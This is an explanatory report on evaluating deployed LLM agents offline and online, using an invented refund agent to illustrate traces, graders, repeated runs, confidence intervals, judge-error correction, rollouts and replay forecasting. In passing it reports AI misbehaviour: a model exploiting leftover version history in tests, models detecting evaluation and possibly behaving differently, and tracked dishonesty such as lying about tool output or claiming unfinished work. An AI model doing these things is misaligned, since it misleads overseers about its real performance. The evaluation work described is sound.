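# Offline and Online Evaluation of Deployed LLM Agents, and the Assessment of Intermediate Artifacts

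## What a deployed agent produces and how it can be scored

An LLM agent is a software system in which a large language model (LLM) chooses successive actions to reach a goal. Most of those actions are tool calls, in which the model writes a request and ordinary software carries it out, for instance by searching a database or making a payment. Companies run such agents in customer service, programming and research, where a mistake can cause a wrong payment as well as a wrong answer. Teams therefore score their agents before release, on cases they choose and in a setting where nothing reaches a user (*offline evaluation*), and after release, on live use (*online evaluation*).

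### A refund agent, step by step

In an invented example, an online shop lets an agent handle refunds. A customer writes that the kettle from order 4417 arrived cracked and asks for a refund to her credit card. The kettle cost $48, she paid with a gift card, and the parcel arrived 38 days ago. The shop accepts refund requests for 45 days after delivery, up from 30 until recently, and issues refunds only to the original payment method. The agent reads the request, retrieves the refund policy, writes a plan, calls an eligibility check, refunds $48 to the gift card and replies to explain why the money did not go to the credit card.

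That single attempt, from the request to the final result, is a *run*. Its *trace* is the ordered record of inputs, model outputs, tool calls and their results, times and costs. Terms vary between teams. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers, calls an attempt a "trial" and its record a "transcript". Each step of the refund run leaves something an evaluator can inspect.

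| Step | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|
| Read the request | A case note: order 4417, kettle, cracked on arrival, customer wants credit card |
| Retrieve the policy | The search query, and the passage that came back with its version date |
| Write a plan | A short list: check eligibility, refund, reply |
| Call the eligibility check | The arguments of the call, and the answer: eligible, $48, gift card |
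| Issue the refund | The arguments of the payment call, the tool's answer, and a new payment record |
| Reply | The message to the customer |

The *final result* is what the run delivers, in this case the reply and the new payment record. Everything else in the table is an *intermediate artifact*, including the case note, which stays in storage and will be read again by the agent if the customer writes back.

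The reply and the payment record need separate checks, because one can be right while the other is wrong. In Anthropic's example, a flight agent says it has made a booking, and the check is whether the reservation exists in the database. The tool's response can't replace a check of the record either. In one variant of a returns case in *AGIBenchmark* (2026), a test of general-purpose agents, the first refund call returns "processing", and only a later lookup shows whether the refund completed or failed. If the agent tells the customer before that lookup that she has her money, the claim is unverified.

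In this report, an intermediate artifact is anything a run produces or updates on the way, and the final result is whatever it delivers. Tools and guardrails (the rules and filters that block forbidden actions) are parts of the agent, and only their outputs are artifacts. *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (Mohammadi, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, describes a different division by Xia and colleagues, who propose making evaluation a continuous part of building and running an agent. They use "pipeline" for prompts, intermediate results and final results, and "artifacts" for goals, memory, plans, tools, guardrails and the like. For the refund agent, the customer's message and the reply would belong to the pipeline, and the plan and the case note to the artifacts. That split may well suit someone designing the system, but it is awkward for scoring because the retrieved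 policy would belong to both groups, as an intermediate result of a search and as knowledge the agent holds.

### Where the cases come from and what the evaluator scores

Offline evaluation uses cases the team chose, while online evaluation uses cases that come from users. Either kind can score the final result or an intermediate artifact, so offline tests can examine traces and live monitoring can examine final answers.

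Published usage of "online" adds to the confusion. Mohammadi and colleagues count tests with simulated users as "online" evaluation, along with live monitoring, because a simulation reacts to the agent and a static dataset does not. By that definition, a test like *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) would be online. In that test, one language model played the customers of an invented shop and an invented airline while another handled their requests. No real customers took part, and every case came from the researchers' own list. For a team deciding whether to release an agent, the results are offline evidence, even though the simulated customers react to the agent.

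Crossing the two questions gives four places to put a check on the refund agent.

| | Final result | Intermediate artifact |
|---|---|---|
| **Chosen cases (offline)** | Run the kettle case on a test copy of the shop's database. Afterwards it must hold exactly one refund, of $48, to the gift card, and the reply must state the amount. | In the same test run, the retrieved passage must be the 45-day policy and not the withdrawn 30-day one. |
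| **Live use (online)** | An hour after a real run, look up the payment. It must have completed, and its amount must match the one in the reply. | Before a real refund goes out, compare the arguments of the payment call with the eligibility answer and the order's means of payment. |

The evaluator has less information in the bottom row. Someone wrote down the correct outcome for the kettle case in advance, but no one has done so for this morning's requests, so the live checks compare one record with another or with a rule. These checks can pass a wrong refund when the records match. For example, if the eligibility tool returns $84 instead of $48, the payment and the reply will both show $84.

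Some checks work in either row. *LedgerAgent* (2026) describes a gate, which is code that compares a proposed action with the records the agent has already read. In a retail task from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, a customer wanted the $989.70 refund for a returned tablet sent to a Mastercard. The order had been paid for with a gift card, and policy allowed refunds only to the original payment method or a gift card on file. The gate blocked the refund call and returned the reason to the model, which changed the payment method and completed the task. The case was simulated, but the gate doesn't need an answer key, so a shop could use the same code to check live payments before they go through.

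### Code checks, LLM judges and human reviewers

Anthropic outlines a plan for grading a similar refund task with both code and a language model. The code checks that the ticket's status is "resolved" and the refund's is "processed", that the agent verified the customer's identity and refunded no more than $100, and that the conversation took at most ten turns. The language model judges whether the agent showed empathy, explained the resolution clearly and followed the policy it had fetched.

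A *code check* is a program that compares something in the trace or the database with a stated condition. It is fast and inexpensive, and it gives the same verdict every time on the same input. Most of the work is in making the condition precise enough to program. Yao and colleagues score a τ-bench run by multiplying two values, each 0 or 1, for whether the final database equals the expected one and whether the agent's messages contain the required information. This method works only if each case has a single correct ending. They therefore revised the simulated customers' instructions repeatedly, trying an agent on each revision, and ran every retail task more than 40 times to look for ambiguity in the ones that agents rarely passed. Even so, the check on the messages is crude. In one case the customer asks how much she would save in each of two ways, but the code only searches the replies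 for "54.04" and "41.64", so an agent that swapped the two figures would pass.

Code-based checks also reject some correct work. Anthropic reports that a check in CORE-Bench, a benchmark on reproducing scientific results, rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…". The score of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 42% to 95% after researchers fixed this and other faults and gave the model a less restrictive software harness. Anthropic also advises against requiring a fixed sequence of tool calls, because agents regularly find valid routes that the test's designer did not foresee. A test of the refund agent should verify that it checked eligibility before paying, but not whether it looked up the order or the policy first.

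An *LLM judge* is a language model that scores a result, a step or a trace against written criteria. It can assess things that ordinary code can't check, such as whether a reply explained the gift card clearly. It needs criteria that leave little room for interpretation, and it needs the relevant evidence. For example, it can't tell whether a reply follows the policy without seeing the policy. It also needs to be calibrated against human verdicts. Anthropic recommends using a separate judge for each criterion and allowing it to answer "Unknown".

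The known faults of judges are systematic. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) lists a preference for answers in a certain position, for longer answers and for the judge model's own writing. *BabelJudge* (2026) adds faults specific to traces. Judges may favour the longer trace whether or not the extra steps help, miss a call to a tool that was never available, or miss a wrong value in a tool's arguments. Missing a wrong value is a serious weakness when an agent pays out money, which is a good reason to check amounts with code instead. Judges are also inconsistent. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a judge agreed with itself on repeated trials 86% of the time, and different judges agreed with each other 76% of the time. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found that even judges with high consistency on retest often have severe position bias.

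A *human reviewer* reads the trace or the result and gives a verdict. Mohammadi and colleagues call human evaluation the gold standard for subjective qualities and safety-critical judgments. Reviewers need domain knowledge and time, so no shop will have staff read every refund. They also tire and disagree. *The Coin Flip Judge?* cites earlier figures showing that people comparing chatbot answers agreed 81% of the time in the MT-Bench dataset and 66% in Chatbot Arena. Some of that disagreement comes from the case itself. Anthropic's test of a good case is whether two experts would independently reach the same verdict. If two of the shop's managers cannot agree whether a hairline crack counts as damage, the shop needs to clarify its policy before scoring the agent.

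Anthropic prefers to grade with code where possible, an LLM where necessary, and people sparingly, to validate the rest. There is some evidence that code and LLM judges catch different things. *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on simulated customer-service cases in regulated fields such as banking and insurance. Code checked the order of events and the agent's permissions, and a judge checked requirements about meaning, such as a ban on misleading promises. The graders faulted the procedure in 466 runs that had reached the right business result. The judge alone rejected 329 of them, code alone rejected 38, and both rejected 99. The 329 rejections are the least certain because they depend entirely on the judge being right.

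### Why the same case can end differently

A team that runs the kettle case twice without changing anything may see one pass and one failure. The model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and usually picks each token partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero the model should always pick the most likely token, yet identical requests can still get different outputs. Willison (2025) quotes an explanation from Thinking Machines Lab that servers process requests in batches, and that the batch size varies with load and slightly changes the results of the computation. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) adds causes outside the model, including ambiguous instructions, tool errors, slow or rate-limited services, and retry and timeout settings.

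Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured the effect on 500 programming tasks. They ran each of twelve agent configurations ten times on every task, for 60,000 runs in all. Depending on the configuration, the success rate differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst of the ten passes through the tasks. Setting the temperature to zero did not remove the spread. In one example, two runs at temperature zero were identical for 93 tokens, then one continued "Let me search" and the other "Let me check". The first run searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and solved the task. The refund agent could fail in the same way if a slightly different search query returned the old 30-day policy and the agent refused a refund to a customer on day 38.

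Two runs of a web agent through the same tasks can have nearly equal success rates and still disagree on many individual tasks, according to *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026). Results were more consistent in *ContractBench* (2026), where 86.6% of model-task pairs gave the same result in all three runs, and most of the variation came from eight tasks that depended on timing. Three matching runs are weak evidence of consistency, though, because an agent that passes a task 95% of the time will pass it three times in a row only about 86% of the time.

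The scorer adds its own noise. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) reports that, for two models, the success rate had a standard deviation of 1.21 and 0.70 points across three runs of the agent. When an LLM judge scored one fixed set of traces three times, the standard deviations were 0.95 and 0.79 points. A small change in a judged score may therefore come from the judge rather than the agent.

Since one run can mislead, evaluators repeat each case and report one of two summaries. The older, *pass@k*, is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. Yao and colleagues introduced *pass^k*, the chance that all k succeed. If a case succeeds in c of n runs, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, the estimates are

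pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

and the evaluator averages them over all cases. Suppose the refund agent handles the kettle case correctly in 8 of 10 runs. For k = 3, pass@k is 100%, because only two runs failed and any three must include a success. Pass^k is 56/120, or about 47%. The gap is wide in practice too: one of the programming agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 34.4% of tasks on an average single attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% all five times. A programmer can discard four bad patches and keep the fifth. The shop has no such freedom, since a customer sees only one run and a second attempt at a payment may refund her twice, so pass^k is the figure to watch for an agent like this one.

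## What offline and online evaluation can each establish

Most tests are clearly either offline, run on chosen cases with no effect on users, or online, run on the deployed agent's live use. A few common arrangements are harder to classify, and how a team classifies them affects what it can conclude from a good score.

### Cases at the boundary

An LLM judge that reads all of yesterday's refund traces every night is doing online evaluation, because the cases came from customers and the money has already moved. An engineer might call it offline because it runs as a batch job and no customer is waiting. But the delay only changes what the team can do with the score, since a nightly check can't stop a payment as a check during the run could. *Evaluation-Driven Development of LLM Agents* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, 2024) equates online evaluation with runtime and offline evaluation with development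 and redevelopment, so a nightly job falls between its two categories.

Tests with simulated users, such as τ-bench, are offline evaluations even when the simulated users respond freely. A 95% pass rate on such a test is no evidence of what share of real customers get the right refund.

A *shadow run* is the hardest to classify as offline or online. A new version receives a copy of each live request while the current version handles the original, and surrounding software blocks the new version's payments and discards its replies. A shadow run is best treated as offline evaluation with live inputs, because the new version isn't deployed and its final result never takes effect. If the new version asks the customer for a photo of the cracked kettle, the customer never sees the question, so the run either stops there or continues with whatever the customer told the current version. A shadow run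 can therefore show how a new version begins to handle today's requests, but often not whether it would have completed them. Replay, which feeds recorded inputs to a new version, has the same weakness.

### Building a suite and blocking a release

Anthropic advises starting a test suite with 20 to 50 simple tasks taken from real failures. Early changes to an agent tend to have large effects, so a small suite can detect them. Good sources of cases include the checks developers already do by hand, the bug tracker and the support queue. For tests that run on every code change, hamel.dev's *How are evaluations used differently in CI/CD vs. monitoring production?* (2025) describes suites that often have 100 or more examples and cover core features, past bugs and known edge cases. It favours code checks over LLM judges for these tests because the team pays for every test each time the suite runs.

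Each case needs a reference solution, a known output that passes all its checks. Without one, a team can't tell an impossible case from a hard one. If a strong model never passes a case in many attempts, Anthropic treats the case as probably broken. Anthropic also reports that METR, an AI evaluation group, found faulty tasks in its own benchmark. The instructions told agents to reach a stated score, but the grading code required them to exceed it, so models that followed the instructions lost points.

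The suite should include cases where the right action is to do nothing. When Anthropic built tests for web search in its chat product, it included questions the model should look up and questions it should answer from memory, since testing only the first kind could produce a model that searches for almost everything. Similarly, an agent that refunds everyone would pass a refund suite made only of valid claims, so the suite also needs invalid ones, such as a claim from a customer who writes on day 46. Every run should start from a clean copy of the environment. On some internal tasks, Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage by reading the version history left by earlier attempts. In the shop's case, if a payment record remained from the first run, the order would already be refunded when the second run began.

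A suite also needs version numbers, because the correct result for a case can change. In the kettle case, the request came on day 38, so the correct result was a refusal under the old 30-day policy and is a $48 refund under the 45-day policy. If someone updates the expected answer without recording the change, the agent's score will differ even though the agent is the same. Two scores are comparable only if they come from the same version of the cases, the checks, the judge and its prompt, and the test database.

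A *release gate* is a rule that stops a new version from going live unless its results on the suite meet stated conditions. Requiring every regression test to pass works badly for agents. If a suite has 100 cases and the agent passes each of them 99% of the time, all 100 will pass in 37% of attempts (0.99 to the power of 100). Developers then rerun the suite until it passes, so the gate ends up testing whether the agent can pass the whole suite at least once. It is better to run each case several times and decide in advance how many runs must pass. The shop could still require every run to meet a few conditions, such as never refunding more than the order total.

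Some cases should be left out of a gate. Anthropic separates regression cases, which the agent should pass nearly every time, from capability cases, which start with a low pass rate and show what the agent can't yet do. The shop might keep a capability case in which one parcel held three orders and two of the items arrived broken. Failing that case shouldn't block a version that improves everything else. Once the agent passes a capability case reliably, the case can move into the regression set.

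### How much a pass rate establishes

Suppose a new version passes 184 of 200 cases, or 92%. If those cases are an independent random sample of the requests the shop receives, the usual 95% interval for the true rate comes from the normal approximation:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

If an agent succeeds on 92% of 200 test requests, the approximate 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from 88.2% to 95.8%. Its true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about one request in 24 to one in nine.

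This formula is unreliable for small suites. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with known true rates and counted how often the interval contained the truth. With 100 cases, the nominal 95% interval did so only 92.5% of the time. If an agent passes all 20 cases of a small suite, the formula gives an interval from 100% to 100%, which is absurd. They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval,

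[p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

If an agent passes 184 of 200 cases, the 95% Wilson interval for its pass rate runs from 87.4% to 95.0%. If it passes 20 of 20, the lower end of the interval is 84%. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, recommends Wilson intervals for pass/fail results on fewer than 100 cases. In Arawjo's simulations, the bootstrap, a popular method that resamples the data, gave intervals that were too narrow almost everywhere.

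These intervals account only for chance in which cases entered the suite and how the runs went. An interval that treats forty variants of the kettle case as independent will be too narrow. Bowyer and colleagues found that the standard correction for such clusters also fails when the suite is small. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, instead use models that split the variance in benchmark results into its sources and estimate how difficult each item is. A formula cannot establish whether a team's hand-picked cases resemble live requests.

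This uncertainty also affects the release gate. Suppose the gate requires a 90% pass rate on 200 cases drawn at random from past requests. It will block a version whose true pass rate is 92% about 12% of the time, and release one whose true pass rate is 88% about 23% of the time. Raising the threshold makes it less likely that the gate releases a bad version, but more likely that it blocks a good one.

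A better way to compare two versions is to run both on the same cases and look at where their results differ. Suppose the current version passes 184 of 200 cases and the new one passes 188. Their results differ on ten cases, of which only the new version passes seven and only the current version passes three. If the versions were equally good, a split at least as uneven as seven to three would occur about a third of the time, so the four extra passes are weak evidence of improvement. Arawjo recommends such paired comparisons because variation that both versions share cancels out.

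The clearest limit of a test suite is that it can miss rare failures. If the agent pays a refund twice in one run out of every 1,000, there is about an 82% chance (0.999^200) that 200 representative cases will all miss the fault. A 95% chance of seeing it at least once would take about 3,000 runs. Even if 200 runs show no double payments, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%. At 5,000 refund requests a day, a hypothetical but plausible volume for a large shop, a one-in-1,000 fault would cause about five double payments daily.

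### Repeating each case

Running each of the 200 cases five times shows how consistently the agent handles them. The resulting 1,000 runs still cover only 200 cases, so they don't show how the agent handles requests the suite leaves out.

Running each case several times reveals failures that an average hides. If each run of a case succeeds independently 90% of the time, the probability of at least one success in eight runs (pass@8) is 99.999999%, while the probability that all eight succeed (pass^8) is 0.9 to the power of 8, or about 43%.

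The 43% figure assumes that every case has the same 90% success rate. An agent that always passes 180 of the 200 cases and always fails the other 20 also averages 90%, but it passes 90% of the cases eight times out of eight. This agent has 20 specific faults to fix, while the first is erratic and may need a change that makes it more consistent. A team can tell them apart only if it runs each case several times and records the results by case. The runs must also be independent. Anthropic warns that several attempts may fail together for a shared reason, such as a test machine running out of memory, in which case the repeats add little information.

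### Measuring live use

Tests before release usually take place in controlled environments, which can't reproduce all the ways people will use a system. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives this as a main reason to keep measuring after release. It also cites reports of models detecting that they are being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that those models behave differently in tests than in real use. NIST (2026) lists how often to monitor and how to combine automated and human checks among the open questions.

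Scoring every live run with a code check costs almost nothing, but an LLM judge is expensive and a human reviewer far more so. Teams therefore score a sample, and how they draw it depends on what they want to know. A random sample estimates how often the agent fails. A sample of complaints and unusually long runs finds more failures per hour of reading, but its failure rate is not a valid estimate of the rate among all customers. The shop can do both if it records each run's probability of being sampled. For example, it might review every refund above $500 and a random 2% of the other runs, then count each of those other sampled runs 50 times when estimating the overall rate.

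The page from hamel.dev suggests scoring sampled traces after the fact, tracking a confidence interval for each measure and investigating when the lower end crosses a threshold. Suppose the shop wants a success rate of at least 90% and samples 400 runs a day. With 372 successes, the lower end of the Wilson interval is 90.1%. With 370, it is 89.5%, which triggers an investigation even though 92.5% of the sampled runs succeeded. A rule this sensitive suits an alert that takes someone an hour of reading to investigate, but it would be a poor trigger for automatically withdrawing a version.

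Live checks mostly have to work without a reference answer, for instance by looking for two refunds on one order. Evidence about whether the agent acted correctly sometimes arrives after the run, as when a customer disputes a charge two weeks later or writes again the next day about the same purchase. Teams can attach such events to the original trace, but the most recent runs will always look better than they are because complaints about them haven't come in yet.

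Users also give direct signals, such as ratings and bug reports. Anthropic notes that these reveal problems no one anticipated and come with real examples. However, they are sparse, come from a self-selected group, skew towards severe problems and seldom explain what went wrong. With a refund agent, a customer who is correctly refused a refund on day 60 has a reason to press thumbs-down, while one who receives $84 for a $48 kettle has good reason not to report it. If the shop tuned its agent to these ratings, it would therefore reward overpayment.

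### Correcting a judge's flag rate

Suppose an LLM judge reads a large random sample of live refund runs and flags 8% of them as failures. The true failure rate is probably not 8%, because the judge misses some failures and flags some good runs. A team can measure both kinds of error by having people label a set of runs that the judge has also scored. The judge's *sensitivity* is the share of real failures that it flags. Its *specificity* is the share of good runs that it does not flag.

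Say the sensitivity is 0.80 and the specificity 0.95. If the true failure rate is θ, the judge will flag a share p of all runs, where

p = 0.80 × θ + 0.05 × (1 − θ).

The first term is the failures it catches and the second is the false alarms. Solving for θ gives the general correction

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1),

and here θ = (0.08 − 0.05) / 0.75 = 0.04. The true rate is 4%, half of what the judge reported. The counts make the reason plain. Among 10,000 runs there are 400 failures, of which the judge flags 320. There are also 9,600 good runs, and it wrongly flags 5% of those, or 480. Three-fifths of the flags are false alarms even though the judge is right about 95% of good runs, because good runs are so much more common.

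Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for imperfect medical tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges and adds an interval that covers uncertainty in both the sample and the judge's error rates. Uncertainty in the error rates can contribute more than the sampling uncertainty. If the shop had judged 2,000 live runs and measured the two error rates on 100 failures and 200 good runs, the interval around the 4% would stretch from 0 to about 8%. Almost all of that width comes from uncertainty in the false-alarm rate, which applies to the 96% of runs that are good. With 2,000 labelled good runs instead of 200, the interval would shrink to roughly 2% to 6%.

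The formula can also give a negative failure rate, which is impossible. This happens if, for example, the judge flags only 3% of runs when its false-alarm rate is supposedly 5%. Lee and colleagues cut their interval off at zero. A negative result also suggests that the specificity has changed since it was measured, or that the measurement was poor.

Changing the agent version can also change the judge's error rates. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) studies what happens when evaluators measure a judge's errors once and reuse the figures for different models. Reuse distorts the estimates more as the denominator of the correction, sensitivity + specificity − 1, gets smaller. On biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, this quantity was 0.09 for a judge grading one model's answers and 0.38 for the same judge grading another's. Using one calibration for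 both models led to a confident conclusion that the better model was worse.

The refund agent's developers could also be misled in a milder way. Suppose a new version writes more polished replies, so the judge raises fewer false alarms and its specificity rises from 0.95 to 0.97. The true failure rate stays at 4%. The judge now flags 6.1% of runs, and correcting that figure with the judge's old sensitivity and specificity gives an estimated failure rate of 1.4%. The team would conclude that failures had fallen by almost two-thirds, although the rate had not changed. Each new version therefore needs some human labels of its own.

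### Combining human labels with judge scores

*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) corrects a judge's average score without estimating the judge's sensitivity and specificity separately. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues developed it in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) for scientific data in which a few measurements accompany many machine predictions. It needs no assumption about how the predictions arise. *AutoEval Done Right* (2024) applied it to model evaluation. People label a small random sample. The evaluator then computes the average error of the automatic scores on that sample and subtracts it from the average automatic score over the large set.

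Suppose the shop takes a random sample of 10,500 live runs and the judge scores them all. Reviewers read 500 of them, chosen at random, and find 20 failures. The judge flagged 40 of the same 500, so its rate is too high by (40 − 20)/500, or 4 percentage points. It flagged 8% of the other 10,000 runs. The PPI estimate of the failure rate is 8% − 4% = 4%.

The reviewers' labels alone, with 20 failures in 500, also give an estimate of 4%, but the methods differ in precision. The margins below follow from the variance formulas from Lee and colleagues and from *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026), with the judge's sensitivity still at 0.80 and its specificity at 0.95.

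| Method | Estimated failure rate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's flags, uncorrected | 8% | ±0.5 points |
| Correction by sensitivity and specificity | 4% | ±2.8 points |
| Plain PPI | 4% | ±2.1 points |
| The 500 human labels alone | 4% | ±1.7 points |
| PPI++ | 4% | ±1.5 points |

The judge's uncorrected score has the narrowest margin of error, but it is centered on the wrong number. Plain PPI is more precise than the correction by sensitivity and specificity, as Chen and colleagues prove for large samples, but in this example both are less precise than the reviewers' labels alone. The judge makes so many mistakes relative to the few real failures that correcting for them adds more noise than its 10,000 extra scores remove. Lee and colleagues found a similar problem on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. With each of the seven judges they tried, human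 labels alone would have given lower variance than the corrected estimate. On AlpacaEval, another benchmark, the judge did help.

The last row avoids this problem by giving the judge less weight. PPI++ starts from the human estimate and adds a fraction λ of the difference between the judge's rate on the unlabelled runs and its rate on the labelled ones. At λ = 0 the judge has no influence, and at λ = 1 the result is plain PPI. The best λ here is about 0.37. In a large sample, this weighting should never do worse than the human labels alone.

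The gain is still modest. According to Arawjo, using the judge multiplies the effective number of human labels by about 1/(1 − ρ²(1 − m/N)), where ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the human labels, m is the number of human labels and N is the total number of runs. In the shop's case ρ² is 0.29, so the judge is worth about 190 extra human labels. Arawjo suggests that a judge is worth using when ρ² is at least 0.4 and too poor to use when it is below 0.2. Arawjo's software does not give corrected results with fewer than 15 human labels. For a failure that affects 4% of runs, even 15 is far too few, since most samples of that size would contain one failure or none.

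The correction is still needed when the judge agrees closely with people. In Arawjo's simulations of rating-scale scores, tests on raw judge scores gave the most false findings when several standard measures of agreement were between 0.80 and 0.90, a range researchers often call almost perfect. A judge can agree closely with people and still have a small systematic preference, and a large sample will make the resulting difference look significant.

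PPI needs human labels from a random sample. In the shop's example, reviewers who read only the runs that the judge flagged will find ten times as many failures per hour, but their labels can't go into the formula as if they were random. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most uses of PPI in AI evaluation assume the evaluator picks items without regard to earlier results, though some extensions relax this assumption. PPI also needs the labelled runs to resemble the ones it corrects. Lee and colleagues show that PPI becomes biased when the true failure rate differs between the two sets, while the older correction by sensitivity and specificity does not, provided the judge's error rates stay the same. PPI++ is therefore the better choice for a shop that can have people label a random part of each month's live runs. If the shop's only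 labels come from the test suite, which is deliberately full of difficult cases, the older correction is safer.

### Gradual rollout and A/B tests

After a version passes the gate, and perhaps a shadow run, the team can release it in stages to limit the damage from anything those tests missed. In a *gradual rollout*, the shop might send the new version 1% of requests on the first day, then 5%, then 25%, and return everyone to the old version if the failure rate passes a set limit. At 5,000 requests a day, the first stage has 50 runs. If the new version pays the wrong amount in one run out of 50, the shop would make about one wrong payment that day, compared with 100 at full release, and would have a 64% chance of making at least one. For a fault that occurs once in 1,000 runs, the chance is only 5%. The early stages are therefore useful for catching frequent failures but will usually miss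 rare ones.

A rollout alone doesn't show that the new version is better, because a sale or a batch of badly packed kettles could explain a difference between this week's results and last week's. An *A/B test* removes this problem by randomly assigning customers to the two versions over the same period. Apart from the version they use, the groups differ only by chance, so a large enough difference in results can be attributed to the version. The shop should assign customers rather than single requests, because otherwise someone who writes twice may encounter both versions, and one version may be working from a case note that the other wrote.

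The number of users needed depends mostly on how small a difference matters. For a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

Detecting an improvement from 92% to 94% takes about 2,550 customers per version. The large shop gets that many in a day or so, but a shop with 50 requests a day would need more than three months. The team has to choose the sample size before it starts. If it checks the results every morning and stops on the first day the difference looks significant, it will far too often declare a winner when the versions perform equally well.

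Anthropic values A/B tests because they measure outcomes for actual users, such as task completion, but notes that they reveal little about why one version did better. When an agent's results need an LLM judge, a difference in flag rates can also come from the judge, because random assignment makes the two groups of users comparable but doesn't make the judge equally accurate on both versions. Fiedler's results are a good reason to have people label some runs from each group.

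### Whether a team needs both

The argument that neither offline nor online evaluation is enough alone has three premises. The first is that chosen test cases omit failures no one has thought of. Simulated users and machine-generated cases weaken this premise a little because they can produce surprises, but only those their generator is able to produce. Even a perfectly representative suite would usually miss a one-in-1,000 fault.

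The second premise is that live data lack reference answers and comparable conditions. An A/B test makes the conditions comparable but doesn't supply reference answers, and a team can run one only on a version it is willing to give to customers.

The third is that live failures harm people. Online evaluation counts a wrong refund only after someone has received it. Blocking suspicious payments and releasing in stages reduce the number of people affected, but not to zero. A shadow run avoids the harm but doesn't show how a live run would have ended.

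If all three hold, a team needs offline evaluation to establish that a version is safe enough to try on actual users, and online evaluation to establish how the agent performs for them.

A small team may object that it doesn't need both a test suite and monitoring. For example, a shop might get 15 refund requests a day and have an agent that only drafts decisions, with an employee reading every draft before any money moves. The employee already checks each live run before it can do harm, with better judgment than an LLM judge, so a test suite might seem to add only work. Anthropic acknowledges that teams can get surprisingly far at first with manual testing and intuition. Another small team might have an agent that fills in the same internal form from the same database every night. If its test suite covers every type of entry, monitoring could seem unnecessary.

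The first objection is largely right as long as the employee reviews the agent's work carefully. That protection is gone if the shop lets the agent pay without approval, or if there are so many drafts that she only skims them. Even with her there, someone will want to know whether a changed prompt still handles last month's awkward requests. Keeping 20 of those requests in a file and rerunning them is offline evaluation, and it takes perhaps an afternoon.

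The second team's position is weaker, because its suite tests the form and the database as they were when someone wrote the cases. If a supplier changes what a field means, the agent can start entering wrong values while every test still passes. Reading ten random live traces a week would take little effort and help catch this. If the fault affected a tenth of entries, the chance of missing it would be about 35% after one week and about 1.5% after four.

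## Replaying live traffic before a release

A team about to release a new version often has thousands of real requests that the current version has already handled. Replaying them on the new version is still offline evaluation, but customers supplied the mix of cases, so the team can use the results to forecast how often the new version will fail in live use. Unlike a shadow run, a replay can use weeks of stored traffic at once.

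OpenAI has tested the idea at scale. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe a method they call *deployment simulation*. They replayed ChatGPT conversations with models that OpenAI was about to release or had recently released, and compared the forecasts with what happened. They measured misbehaviour, such as lying about a tool's output, rather than whether users got their tasks done, so their results are only indirect evidence of how well a replay would forecast an agent's success rate.

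### Five steps from old conversations to a forecast

1. The team takes a uniform random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. For each one it keeps the conversation up to and including that message, called the *prefix*, and deletes the rest.
2. The candidate model writes the next response to each prefix, in a setting as close to live use as the team can make it.
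3. An automated audit searches the new responses for kinds of misbehaviour that no one has tracked before.
4. The team adds any important finds to its list, freezes a grader for each item (an LLM judge with a fixed prompt) and counts the flags. The share of flagged responses is the forecast.
5. After the release, the team runs the same frozen graders on live traffic and compares the two rates.

Freezing the graders keeps the two rates comparable, though both are still uncorrected flag rates.

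Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations held with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were disallowed content, such as help with violent crime, and most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as claiming to have finished work that the model hadn't done. GPT-5 Thinking graded the responses.

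The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the release, then improved its pipeline and registered new ones on April 20. The main results use the April forecasts, which it made after GPT-5.4 was in live use but before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes on April 21.

### How good the forecasts were

The team compared the simulation with two forecasts that take less work. The first used OpenAI's "challenging prompts", live prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved, and predicted that misbehaviour would rise if the new model did worse on them than the previous model. The second assumed that every rate would stay the same as under the previous model.

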